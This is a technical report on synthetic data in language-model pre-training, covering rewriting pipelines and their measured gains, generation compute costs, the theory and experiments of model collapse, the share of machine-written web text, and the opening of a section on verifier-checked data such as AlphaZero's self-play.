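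A typical pipeline has six steps. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, carried them out as follows:

1. **Choose documents.** They sampled web pages from Common Crawl without filtering for quality.
2. **Write a prompt.** One prompt asked for a full article with the same content in the style of Wikipedia. Another asked for questions and answers covering the whole page.
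3. **Generate.** Mistral 7B, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, read each page and wrote a new version of about 550 tokens.
4. **Filter.** They threw away outputs that were far too short or far too long.
5. **Mix.** They shuffled the rewrites with ordinary web pages in a chosen proportion.
6. **Train.** A new model then trained on the mixture in the usual way.

One of their source pages advertised an intercooler, a part that cools the air entering an engine, for Porsches built from 1978 to 1989. The page repeated the product's name three times, included scraps of the site's menus such as "More Views", and listed every model year separately. The Wikipedia-style version gives the same figures in three tidy paragraphs, without the menu text, but adds the claim that the part is "an ideal choice".

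The question-and-answer version contains mistakes. One question is about the cooling area of the standard part, but the answer is "100% more cooling area than the stock unit". Another is about where the bolts go, because the generator misread "Bolts in stock location", an instruction for fitting the part. The filter checked only length, so mistakes like these could reach the training set.

### Rephrased pages, textbooks and mixtures

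Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. This took over 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one training chip running for an hour). They measured loss on Wikipedia articles and 14 other collections of English text, including books, research papers and patents.

They also tested textbooks that drew much less on the source page. The generator outlined a ten-chapter book on the page's subject, then wrote each chapter from the outline alone, so most of the content came from what it had learned in training.

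| Training data | Compared with web pages alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased pages only | No faster |
| One-third rephrased, two-thirds web | Same loss 5 to 10 times faster at larger data budgets |
| Two-thirds rephrased, one-third web | Similar to one-third rephrased |
| Textbooks only | Notably higher loss |
| One-third textbooks, two-thirds web | Lower loss after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two-thirds textbooks, one-third web | Higher loss |

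Kang and colleagues compared word frequencies and found that ordinary Common Crawl was closer to the test documents than any of the synthetic sets were. This suggests that the gain does not come from rewritten text looking more like the test documents. Every source lacked some words that were common in the tests, which may help to explain why mixtures did better than single sources.

The 5-to-10-fold figure probably overstates what a frontier developer would gain, because the baseline was unfiltered web text. Rewriting a cluttered page as a clean article gives some of the same benefit as quality filtering, which frontier developers already do. Synthetic text also looked less useful as models grew. With 50 billion training tokens, the advantage of adding textbooks shrank in larger models, and the mixture with two-thirds rephrased pages fell slightly behind the one with one-third.

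### What makes a good rewrite

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) started from filtered text and generated over a trillion tokens, changing one part of the pipeline at a time. In most tests, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, half from rewrites and half from FineWeb-HQ, a collection of web pages chosen for their educational value. The rewrites in the table below are of FineWeb-HQ pages, and the scores are averages over 12 benchmarks.

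| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-HQ alone | 11.8 |
| DCLM alone | 13.8 |
| FineWeb-HQ and Wikipedia-style rewrites | 13.1 |
| FineWeb-HQ and tutorials | 14.3 |
| FineWeb-HQ and lists of frequent questions | 14.5 |
| FineWeb-HQ and tables, each with a question | 14.8 |
| FineWeb-HQ and worked mathematics problems | 15.3 |

All the rewrites in the table improved on their source pages. But switching from FineWeb-HQ to DCLM, another filtered web collection, would have helped more than adding Wikipedia-style rewrites. The more structured formats beat FineWeb-HQ by at least 2.5 points, while repeated runs varied by at most about half a point. Their lead over DCLM was smaller, ranging from half a point for tutorials, which could be chance, to 1.5 points for mathematics problems.

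Some of that advantage may come from practice with the format of the tests. Niklaus and colleagues themselves warn against confusing better pre-training data with data that resembles the benchmarks. In a later comparison, adding tables raised the score on a reading-comprehension benchmark by almost 19 points over DCLM. But it lowered the score from 9.3 to 7.7 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a passage. Mixing in real pages restored much of the lost common-sense performance. A model trained on tutorials without any real pages scored 12.3, two points less than one trained on the mixture.

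**Source quality** matters less than whether the text has been rewritten. DatologyAI gave a model 10 billion tokens of good web text and varied the other 10 billion. Average accuracy was 45.6% with ordinary web text, 48.6% with rewrites of ordinary text, and 49.2% with rewrites of the good text already in the mixture. Niklaus and colleagues rewrote pages that their quality classifier had rated lowest. Replacing half of the FineWeb-HQ text with these rewrites raised the score from 11.8 to 13.0. Strict filters discard most web text, so rewriting lets developers recover some of it as well as reuse the text they kept.

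Increasing **generator size** stopped helping much somewhere between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, depending on the study. Niklaus and colleagues got a score of 15.3 with rewrites from a generator with 1 billion parameters and 14.8 with one of 27 billion. Even when the model being trained had 6.2 billion parameters, the best of the larger generators added only 0.2 points. DatologyAI saw a clear gain from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters and little more at 8 billion. Kang and colleagues found 8 billion better than 3 billion, but 70 billion no better than 8 billion, and worse for Wikipedia-style articles. More complicated prompts may need larger generators, since a prompt that asked the generator to plan before rewriting worked better with 4 billion parameters than with 1 billion.

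**Variety** in a generator's output matters more than how exactly it follows instructions. Niklaus and colleagues compared two small open models, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2, as generators of mathematics problems. All of Qwen's outputs had a complete problem and solution, but only 68% of SmolLM2's did. However, 115 of 1,000 Qwen outputs opened with the same text, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. SmolLM2's rewrites still made better training data, with an average score of 16.6 across the four structured formats, against 14.5 for Qwen's.

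Variety also affects how much synthetic text a developer can use before the benefit stops growing. When DatologyAI trained a billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, rewriting everything as questions and answers helped early on, but the advantage over ordinary web text then levelled off. With BeyondWeb, its own mixture of formats and styles, the advantage kept growing.

*Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) reports a similar levelling off in mathematics for SynthLLM, a method that extracts concepts from several documents and recombines them. This allows many more variations than restating single pages, but gains still became small at around 300 billion tokens. Performance peaked at 1 trillion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters and at 4 trillion for one with 3 billion.

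BeyondWeb also produced one of the largest reported speed-ups. An 8-billion-parameter model needed 23 billion tokens of the BeyondWeb mixture to match the accuracy it reached with 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a 7.7-fold saving. But RedPajama is a barely filtered web collection, while the BeyondWeb rewrites came from selected high-quality pages. The saving was 2.7-fold against a mixture that included Nvidia's rephrased text.

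### Two hundred million real tokens

These speed-ups don't show how much synthetic text helps a developer who has run out of real text, because the baselines had plenty of fresh pages. Kim and colleagues measured this in their megadocs experiments by fixing the supply at 164,000 web documents, about 200 million tokens, and looking for the lowest loss a 300-million-parameter model could reach. Their baseline already used the best number of passes over the text and strong weight decay. They tested the models on held-out pages of the same kind, so a model could not do better just by learning a cleaner style.

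The generator, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, rewrote each document up to 32 times as a Wikipedia-style article. Kim and colleagues also tried two ways of making longer documents, which they call *megadocs*. One joined all the rewrites of a document to the original, and the other inserted reasoning between parts of the original.

| Training data, 32 generations per document | Data efficiency | Gain in benchmark accuracy |
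|---|---|---|
| Real text only | 1× | – |
| Real text and separate rewrites | 1.48× | 5% |
| Real text and rewrites joined into megadocs | 1.64× | 6% |
| Real text and documents with inserted reasoning | 1.80× | 9% |

Separate rewrites lowered the loss from 3.55 to 3.41. The benefit grew with each doubling of the number of rewrites per document, starting from two, but had almost levelled off by 32, so hundreds more would probably add little. The benefit of megadocs showed less sign of levelling off. They helped most on long research papers but also helped on pages of about 600 tokens or fewer.

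Megadocs worked better partly because the model could train on them for longer without overfitting. The best run with separate rewrites made 16 passes over the real text. The best megadoc runs made 32 and used a higher proportion of synthetic text, so they took five times as many training steps. When Kim and colleagues kept the settings that suited separate rewrites, megadocs still helped, but their advantage no longer grew with the number of generations.

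Rewriting also adds to the gains from ensembles. Averaging ever more models trained only on real text would lower the loss toward a limit of about 3.31, and adding any of the three kinds of synthetic text lowers that limit by at least 0.12. Measured as in the table, data efficiency would be about 2× with ensembles alone and about 2.9× with ensembles and synthetic text. Text that a model of the same size wrote without a source document did not lower the ensemble's limit.

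Kim and colleagues' data efficiency of 1.8× is far below Kang and colleagues' 5-to-10-fold speed-up, probably because Kim and colleagues compared against a much stronger baseline. Their figure is the better guide for a developer who already filters and repeats text. If training sets keep growing 2.7-fold a year, a 1.8-fold gain would cover about seven months of growth.

### How much of the training set to make synthetic

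The best share of synthetic text seems to depend mainly on what the developer wants to improve. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, added the share of rewrites, R, to the Chinchilla law:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, U)

E(R) replaces the fixed limit E because the lowest loss the model can reach depends on the mixture of text. F, adapted from Lovelace and colleagues' law, penalizes repeating the real text and is zero when real text is plentiful. U is again the number of unique real tokens.

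They fitted the law to small runs with plentiful real text, using rewrites by SmolLM2. When they included the compute used for rewriting, the best share of rewrites for general web text rose from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22, partly because rewriting takes up less of the compute budget as the trained model grows. They then trained four models at 10^22 FLOP, and the one with 32% rewrites did best, with a loss within 1.1% of the prediction.

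| Work | What the researchers measured | Best synthetic share |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Loss on varied English text, Wikipedia-style rewrites | About 30% |
| Roberts and colleagues | Loss on general text | 32% |
| Roberts and colleagues | Loss on answers to exam-style questions | Rising towards 77% |
| Niklaus and colleagues | Average of 12 benchmarks | 60–80% |
| Kim and colleagues | Loss on web pages, with scarce real text | 75–90% |

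When real text is plentiful and the aim is to predict general text, a mix with about a third synthetic text works best. A higher share works better when the aim is to do well on benchmarks, which resemble the rewrites more closely. The best share is also higher when real text is scarce, because the alternative to training on another rewrite is then to repeat the same page. Kim and colleagues' figures slightly overstate the synthetic share because the text counted as synthetic also includes a copy of each real document.

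According to Roberts and colleagues' law, training entirely on rewrites is best for mathematics and code once the compute budget is large enough. This result reflects the generator, SmolLM2, more than rewriting itself. SmolLM2 had trained on specialist collections of mathematics and code, while the real text in this experiment was educational web pages, so a model trained only on the rewrites was partly learning from those specialist collections.

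### Whether the gain comes from the generator's own training

The same objection applies to Kim and colleagues' results, because Llama had trained on about 75,000 times as many tokens as the 200 million in the experiment. If Llama's rewrites passed on some of what it had learned, the method relied on the real text Llama had trained on instead of reducing the amount needed.

Most of the average gain from the generator's rewrites in Roberts and colleagues' results came from kinds of text that the real training data lacked. At 10^22 FLOP, they compared the model trained with 32% rewrites with one trained on real text alone, using 16 collections of test documents. On the eight collections of encyclopaedia articles, news, research papers and general web pages, loss changed by 0.016 bits per byte or less. On code in 100 programming languages, it fell from 1.106 to 0.694, which accounts for a third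 of the average improvement across all 16. Loss also fell a lot on social media posts, which, like code, are rare on educational pages.

Kim and colleagues give three reasons to expect gains even without a stronger generator:

- **Larger students gained more.** When they replaced the 300-million-parameter model with one of 1.5 billion, the improvement in loss grew by at least 0.06. If the benefit came only from a gap in ability between generator and student, it should have shrunk.
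- **A model can learn from its own rewrites.** In an earlier experiment by Kotha and colleagues, Llama 3.1 studied 1.3 million tokens of articles and then answered questions about them. Rereading the articles raised its accuracy by up to 3.5%, while training on 840 million tokens of its own rewrites raised it by 16.6%.
- **Altered copies help in image recognition.** Training on blurred versions of the same pictures improves models of almost every size, although blurring adds no information.

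The first reason is fairly weak, because even the larger student had trained on far less text than Llama. The second is much stronger, since the generator and the student were the same model. But that model had trained on trillions of tokens before it was given the articles, and it needed some of that training to produce useful rewrites. Rewrites from a Llama model with a billion parameters helped little or did harm. The benefit of using a larger generator also levels off early, which supports Kim and colleagues. If the generator's knowledge were the main source of the benefit, a 70-billion-parameter generator should have been clearly better than one with 8 billion.

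A more direct test is to train the generator on the same scarce text as the student. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, did this in three steps. They first searched the training set for pairs of related documents, such as a research paper and a program that implements its method. They then taught a model already trained on that set to write the second document of each pair from the first. Finally, they had it write many new documents, using documents from the set as starting points. The new documents were often more than paraphrases, because the generator had learned how documents on the same subject differ.

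Yang and colleagues tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter model at two scales, with 10 billion unique tokens in a training budget of 200 billion and 50 billion in a budget of a trillion. One comparison model was trained on the real text repeated 20 times. Another, the "oracle", had access to up to 20 times as much unique text. The synthetic documents worked better than repetition at both scales and delivered what they call "a significant fraction" of the oracle's improvement.

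This rules out borrowed knowledge, but two doubts remain. Twenty passes over only 10 billion tokens may be too many for a model of this size, so a baseline with fewer passes or stronger weight decay might have done better. Yang and colleagues also matched the runs by number of training tokens, which leaves out the compute needed to write the synthetic documents.

Roberts and colleagues dealt with the second doubt by including that compute in the budget. They limited the real text to 5 billion tokens and used it to train a generator the same size as the final model. When a 3-billion-parameter model was trained without rewrites, its loss began to rise after three passes over the real text. The best mixture with rewrites beat repetition at every compute budget, and rewrites improved on the best real-text run at every smaller model size. The final models were better than their generators, which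 had been trained with less compute.

So rewriting can save real text without help from a stronger model, as the previous section's argument about limited computing power suggests. How much it saves is less certain. The 1.8× figure comes from a generator with far more knowledge than its student, and the tests without a more knowledgeable generator used at most 50 billion unique tokens. Those tests also do not show whether a model retains rare facts as well when its generator was trained on no more text than the model itself.

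### The compute cost of generation

Rewriting takes much less compute per token than training. A generator with N_g parameters uses about 2N_g operations for each token it reads and another 2N_g for each token it writes. If each rewrite is as long as its source, Roberts and colleagues' estimate of total compute is:

C = 6ND + 4N_g × R × D

The first term is the compute normally used for training, and the second is the compute used to generate the synthetic share, R. If the generator is as large as the model being trained, rewriting adds about 22% to training compute when a third of the tokens are synthetic and 67% when all of them are. A small generator adds far less. In Roberts and colleagues' largest run, the generator, SmolLM2, had 1.7 billion parameters and the model being trained had 22 billion, so rewriting 32% of the text added less than 2%.

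But generating the text can take more compute than training on it when a large generator writes many versions for a small model. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the best run with separate rewrites used about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP for training. Writing 32 versions of every document took roughly three to seven times as much, depending on whether Llama had to reread the document for each version. A frontier developer could lower this ratio by using a generator much smaller than the model being trained.

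Counting operations also assumes that the chips spend their time calculating. When a model writes text, they often spend much of it waiting for data from memory, unless the generator works on many documents at once. Niklaus and colleagues therefore compared four public datasets by the hours of work they took on Nvidia H100 chips:

| Dataset | Generator | Tokens written | GPU-hours | Tokens per GPU-hour |
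|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | 25 billion | Over 10,000 | Under 2.5 million |
| SYNTH | Specially fine-tuned models | 80 billion | 4,000 | 20 million |
| REWIRE | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 400 billion | About 352,000 | 1.1 million |
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters | 486 billion | About 14,700 | 33 million |

FinePhrase, Niklaus and colleagues' own dataset, has more text than REWIRE and took one twenty-fourth as many GPU-hours to generate. In the team's benchmarks, models trained on FinePhrase also did better than those trained on REWIRE. A developer has to generate the text only once and can then train many models on it.

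### What developers disclose

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the most detailed public accounts of synthetic data in pre-training. It describes Trinity Large, an openly available model that Arcee AI released in 2026. The model trained on 17 trillion tokens from a 20-trillion-token mix. DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the project, mostly by rewriting selected documents. About 6.5 trillion of these were English-style web text, a trillion were in other languages and 800 billion were code.

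The technical report does not give the exact share of synthetic data, but it was about 40% if all of this text went into the mix once. Trinity Large uses 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, so training took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. By Roberts and colleagues' formula, rewriting 8 trillion tokens would add about 4% to the training compute with a generator of 1.7 billion parameters, or 19% with one of 8 billion.

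Public figures for other developers more often give the total amount of synthetic text than its share of the training data. Nvidia rephrased about 2 trillion tokens for its Nemotron-CC dataset, according to Niklaus and colleagues, but a dataset's size does not determine how much of it goes into any particular model. DatologyAI lists Kimi K2 and Qwen-2.5, two Chinese models with downloadable weights, among models whose developers have reported substantial use of rephrasing or gains from it.

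The same list includes two commercial models, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's GPT-5. DatologyAI notes that OpenAI singled out synthetic data as a key innovation in GPT-5, but gives no count or share of synthetic tokens for either model. Even a count would not show how much real text the synthetic tokens replaced unless the size of the whole training set were also published.

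## Model collapse from repeated training on model output

*Model collapse* is the damage that can build up when each model in a series learns from the output of an earlier one. Developers can create such a series deliberately, by using each model to write some of the training text for the next, or accidentally, by collecting machine-written text from the web along with everything else. If collapse were unavoidable, synthetic data could only delay a shortage of real data.

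### What counts as collapse

The term "model collapse" became widely known through a *Nature* paper by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less.

Other researchers use the term differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, went through 28 papers and found eight definitions. Many papers never stated theirs, and some used more than one. Four meanings matter most here:

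| Meaning | What happens |
|---|---|
| Vanishing tails | The model stops producing rare cases |
| Shrinking variance | Outputs become more and more alike |
| Rising test loss | Later models predict real data worse than earlier ones |
| Slower scaling | Extra training data lowers the loss less than real data would, or stops lowering it |

The same result can count as collapse under one definition but not another. In an experiment on generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while another group argued that the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

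### A normal distribution fitted to its own samples

A simple example of collapse starts with 100 numbers drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each round replaces them with 100 new numbers, drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and variance calculated from the previous 100.

The usual estimate of variance averages the squared distances from the sample's own mean. The numbers lie a little closer to that mean than to the true one, so the estimate is slightly too small on average. With n numbers per generation, the expected variance after t generations is:

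Expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^t

With 100 numbers, it falls by 1% a generation, and after 100 generations it is 0.99^100, or about 37% of the original.

Correcting the variance estimate by dividing by n − 1 instead of n keeps the expected variance at 1. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves only 99% of the original. The variance therefore shrinks in most runs, but grows enough in a few to keep the average at 1. With 100 numbers per generation, the median run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 generations with the corrected estimate and 13% with the uncorrected one. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that a single run matters more than the average over many, because a developer of large models can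 afford only one.

The mean also drifts, because each sample's mean differs from the previous one by a random amount. With the corrected estimate, the expected squared distance from the true mean grows by 0.01 per generation without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the expected error in Shumailov and colleagues' theorem grows forever because of this drift, not because of the loss of tails.

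### Why rare cases go first

As the variance falls, the share of the most extreme values shrinks fastest. When the variance has fallen to 37% of its original level, values more than one original standard deviation from the mean have fallen from 32% of the total to 10%. Values more than three original standard deviations away have fallen from one in 370 to one in 1.4 million.

Sampling has a similar effect on individual facts. Suppose a fact appears in one document in a million, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates a million documents. There is about a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. If none does, the next model cannot learn the fact from those documents alone. A fact that appears 20 times as often has about a one in 500 million chance of disappearing in the same round.

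A larger dataset preserves the variance much better than it preserves the rarest facts. With a million numbers per generation instead of 100, the normal distribution narrows 10,000 times more slowly. But a larger collection of text also contains rarer facts, and any fact expected to appear once still has a 37% chance of being left out. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that, in a similar simple model, developers could train trillions of models on today's stock of text before the output shrank to a single repeated item. Rare facts, however, can start to disappear in the first generation.

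Common ways of generating text cut the tail further. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps the most likely next tokens until their combined probability reaches a set level, and discards the rest. *Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats synthetic data as a copy of real data with everything beyond a certain rarity missing.

### The experiment in *Nature*

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They gave the model each 64-token passage of the original text and had it generate the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the real one. They trained the next model on that dataset and had it generate a replacement, and so on for nine generations.

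The first model, fine-tuned on the real articles, had a perplexity of 34. When later models trained on none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance degraded only slightly.

Later models wrote less varied text, with more passages to which the first model assigned a high probability. They also wrote some passages that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

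The experiment shows that collapse can happen in a language model, but its main version discarded all the real data after the first round. It also generated text with beam search, which favours typical text from the start because it searches for the most probable continuations.

### Keeping the earlier data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the existing training data with model output and adding the output to it. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on 470 million tokens of short children's stories. Each model then generated a new set of stories of the same size for training the next model. The loss rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the existing data, but stayed the same or fell when they were added to it.

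They explain the difference with a linear model, which predicts a number from d features. Each generation adds T examples, and random noise with variance σ² affects the answers. After n generations, the expected error is:

Replacing: error = n × σ²d/(T − d − 1)

Accumulating: error = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × σ²d/(T − d − 1)

After ten generations, the error is 10 times that of the first model if each new batch of data replaces the last, but only 1.55 times if the batches accumulate. With accumulation, the error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times that of the first model, because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the data. The tenth batch, for example, is a tenth of the accumulated data, so its noise shifts the fit a tenth as much as it would alone and adds a hundredth as much squared error.

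This result requires keeping the real data. If each generation trains only on new synthetic data, even in increasing amounts, the error grows without limit, though more slowly than under plain replacement.

Error that stays bounded can still be higher than it was at the start. In the linear model, the first generation, trained only on real data, has the lowest error. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise criticizes accumulation because too much synthetic data leaves the final model worse than one trained only on real data. The language models trained on accumulated data did not get worse, but they also trained for more steps, which may have helped. Their "real" data were also simple stories with few rare cases to lose, written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In a similar experiment on photographs of faces, accumulation slowed the rise in error but did not stop it, and the generated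 faces seemed to lose details such as glasses.

### New real data mixed with machine text

Developers also collect new real data over time, usually without knowing which documents a machine wrote. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study this case for normal distributions. They pool all old and new data and treat every sample alike. Starting from 100 real samples, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the original, even if all later data are synthetic. It fell to 37% in 100 generations when each generation's data replaced the previous data.

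If any fixed share of the new data is real, the estimates eventually converge on the truth. How fast they do so depends heavily on that share:

| Synthetic share of new data | Data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| Under 50% | About 2× |
| 75% | 4× |
| 90% | 32× |
| 99% | About 10^15× |

When less than half of the training data is synthetic, the synthetic data do not change the rate at which the error falls. When the synthetic share is far above half, the chain of models avoids collapse in theory but hardly improves in practice, and finding and removing the synthetic samples becomes very valuable. With a million samples, 90% to 95% of them synthetic, removing the synthetic ones would help about as much as a thousandfold increase in independent real data.

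Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator repeatedly on mixtures of real and generated pictures. It improved on its starting quality whenever some of the new pictures were real, but more slowly as the synthetic share rose. With a large synthetic share, it eventually stopped improving, which the theory does not predict.

### Strong model collapse

The results so far assume that each generation makes fresh random errors, which partly cancel out in a large pool. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, consider synthetic data that are wrong in a consistent way. For a linear model with d features trained on n examples, a share p of them synthetic, the error is roughly:

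Error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

The first term is the ordinary error from noise, and it shrinks with more data. In the second term, c² measures how far the rule that generated the synthetic answers is from the true rule. If p and c² stay fixed, the second term doesn't shrink, so adding data eventually stops helping. Dohmatob and colleagues conclude that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse in this sense.

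The floor depends on the square of the synthetic share, p, so cutting that share from 10% to 1% lowers the floor a hundredfold. If σ² and c² are both 1, noise adds more error than a 1% synthetic share until there are 10,000 examples per feature. With a 10% share, noise adds more only until there are 100.

The formula also implies that flawed synthetic data can help when real data are scarce. Training on the real examples alone gives an error of σ²d/(n(1 − p)). Adding the synthetic ones lowers it as long as:

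p(1 − p)c² < σ²d/n

When the amounts of real and synthetic data are equal and c² is one-tenth of σ², synthetic data help until there are about 20 real examples per feature, after which they do harm.

Strong collapse therefore requires a synthetic share that doesn't shrink, errors that don't decrease as the dataset grows, and a learner that keeps giving weight to the synthetic examples. How a developer combines real and synthetic data may also matter. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) finds the same floor when a model trains on a mixture, but proves that a simple two-stage procedure removes it.

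Dohmatob and colleagues saw progress level off in small networks that read handwritten digits. Synthetic stories slowed improvement in their 124-million-parameter language model, and the team expected a plateau at larger scale. Kang and colleagues used models up to 24 times as large as that language model and saw gains from one round of training on rephrased pages. They argue that these gains limit how far the collapse theories can be extrapolated.

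Synthetic data that lack rare cases can slow scaling without stopping it. Wang and colleagues assume that synthetic data cover common knowledge correctly but omit everything rarer. A model then learns the common knowledge quickly and plateaus until the real data in the mix contain enough rare cases. Because the synthetic data don't help with rare cases, a model trained on a mix that is one-tenth real needs about ten times as much data in total to start learning them as it would with real data alone.

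### Selecting the outputs

In most collapse experiments, the next model trains on whatever the last one produced. Selection can break the chain of errors. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 answers right, and a checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. It passes 63 right answers and 3 wrong ones, so the error rate falls from 30% to under 5%. In general, checking multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by:

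share of wrong answers accepted / share of right answers accepted

In this example the ratio is one-ninth. A checker that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a ratio of 1 and doesn't reduce the share of wrong answers. If the ratio is low enough that the checker removes more errors than each generation adds, errors stop building up. In Dohmatob and colleagues' formula, this amounts to reducing c², the mismatch that creates the floor. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues on similar grounds that developers can keep scaling with synthetic data if they verify it.

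Selection that removes unusual samples speeds up collapse. In the normal-distribution example, discarding the samples more than two standard deviations from the mean removes fewer than 5% of them, but it cuts the variance by about 23% a generation instead of 1%. The variance would fall below 37% of its original value in four generations instead of 100. A quality filter that mistakes unusual text for bad text would have a similar effect. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites recent work that also found biased selection can accelerate collapse.

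A badly chosen check can also backfire, as it did with the judge that Li, Sun and Deng retrained on its own verdicts. When Shumailov and colleagues penalised their models for repeating phrases, perplexity doubled because the models avoided repeats by writing worse text. Even a perfect checker can only choose among the answers a model produces, so it cannot bring back a kind of case the model no longer generates.

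### Machine-written text on the web

Developers have less control over how much synthetic text they collect than over how much they generate. The largest estimate of the web's machine-written share comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They ran detection programs on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for the programs' errors. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, covered only English pages. Graphite, a firm that helps websites rank higher in search results, counted new articles, and Axios reported the count in *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

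| Work | Pages counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages published since ChatGPT's release | Over a third |
| Graphite | New English articles, since early 2025 | About half |

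The estimates differ partly because of the age of the pages they cover, since new pages are far more likely to contain machine text than old ones. But the 33% and 10% figures both cover English pages of all ages, and both studies used a detector called Open Pangram. Pew did not correct for the detector's errors. It counted pages that AI had written or substantially edited, while Visokay and colleagues counted any AI-generated or AI-edited text. The true share depends a lot on how much AI editing makes a page count as synthetic.

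The overall share is rising by about 8 percentage points a year and would pass half in late 2029 at that rate. Graphite's count suggests that the share among new English articles is already near half, the level above which progress slows in Turgeman and Tirer's model. That model is much simpler than language, so the threshold is only a rough guide.

Machine text is less common on the sites that other sites link to most. Visokay and colleagues estimate 12% for the most central group of sites, 28% for the least central, and about 6% for American government and university sites. A developer who favours well-known sources would therefore collect less machine text than the average suggests.

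### How well the assumptions match frontier training

The least realistic assumption is that synthetic data replaces real data. Common Crawl has archived the web since 2008, and developers can keep using pages from before ChatGPT. Much of the synthetic text they make on purpose is also rewritten from real documents, so each new batch draws on a real source instead of the last batch. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) supports this distinction. In its theory of models that learn from one another, a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the data come from models with stable sources of their own.

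Accumulation is closer to what developers do, but it is still too simple a model. Developers filter the data they have collected and train on a sample of it, so the share of real text in a training set can differ from its share of the collected data. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the loss seems to stabilise when each model trains on a fixed-size sample of accumulated data, but that nobody had proved it would.

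The theory of strong collapse assumes consistent errors, which is more plausible because models share habits. Pew found that, among pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes had become about twice as frequent since 2023, and certain words favoured by AI, such as "delve" and "testament", had more than doubled in frequency. Averaging over more such pages would not remove a bias they all share, and the same would be true of more serious errors, such as a factual mistake that many models make.

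Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that test loss will probably not rise catastrophically, but that models will lose some real tail data, though they leave open how much and how quickly. This conclusion is reasonable, but the repeated-training experiments on language used models with at most 125 million parameters. Average loss would also be a poor measure of the damage. If one kind of text makes up a thousandth of the test data and a model's loss on it doubles from 2 to 4, the average rises by only 0.002, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary variation between training runs.

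## Data made by checking answers in games, proofs and code

Many problems are much easier to check than to solve. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051 takes trial and error, but checking that 83 and 97 are right takes one multiplication. If a *verifier*, such as a proof checker, a program's tests or the rules of a game, can check the answers, a developer can have a model attempt a problem many times and train it on the results. With more compute, the model can make more attempts and so produce more training data.

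### What makes a verifier useful

Suppose an attempt takes compute g to produce and v to check, and the model succeeds with probability p. On average:

Compute per right answer = (g + v) / p

A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts needs, on average, 100 attempts and 100 checks for each right answer. Paying an expert to do those checks would be very expensive, but running a program's tests costs almost nothing.

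The harder the problem, the more reliable the verifier has to be. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, about 1% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it is right 1% of the time, 10,000 attempts produce 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones that pass, so about half of the accepted answers are wrong.

### AlphaZero's games against itself

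Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained AlphaZero without a single human game. The program repeated four steps:

1. Start a game. A neural network, with random parameters at first, takes the position as input and estimates how promising each move is and who will win.
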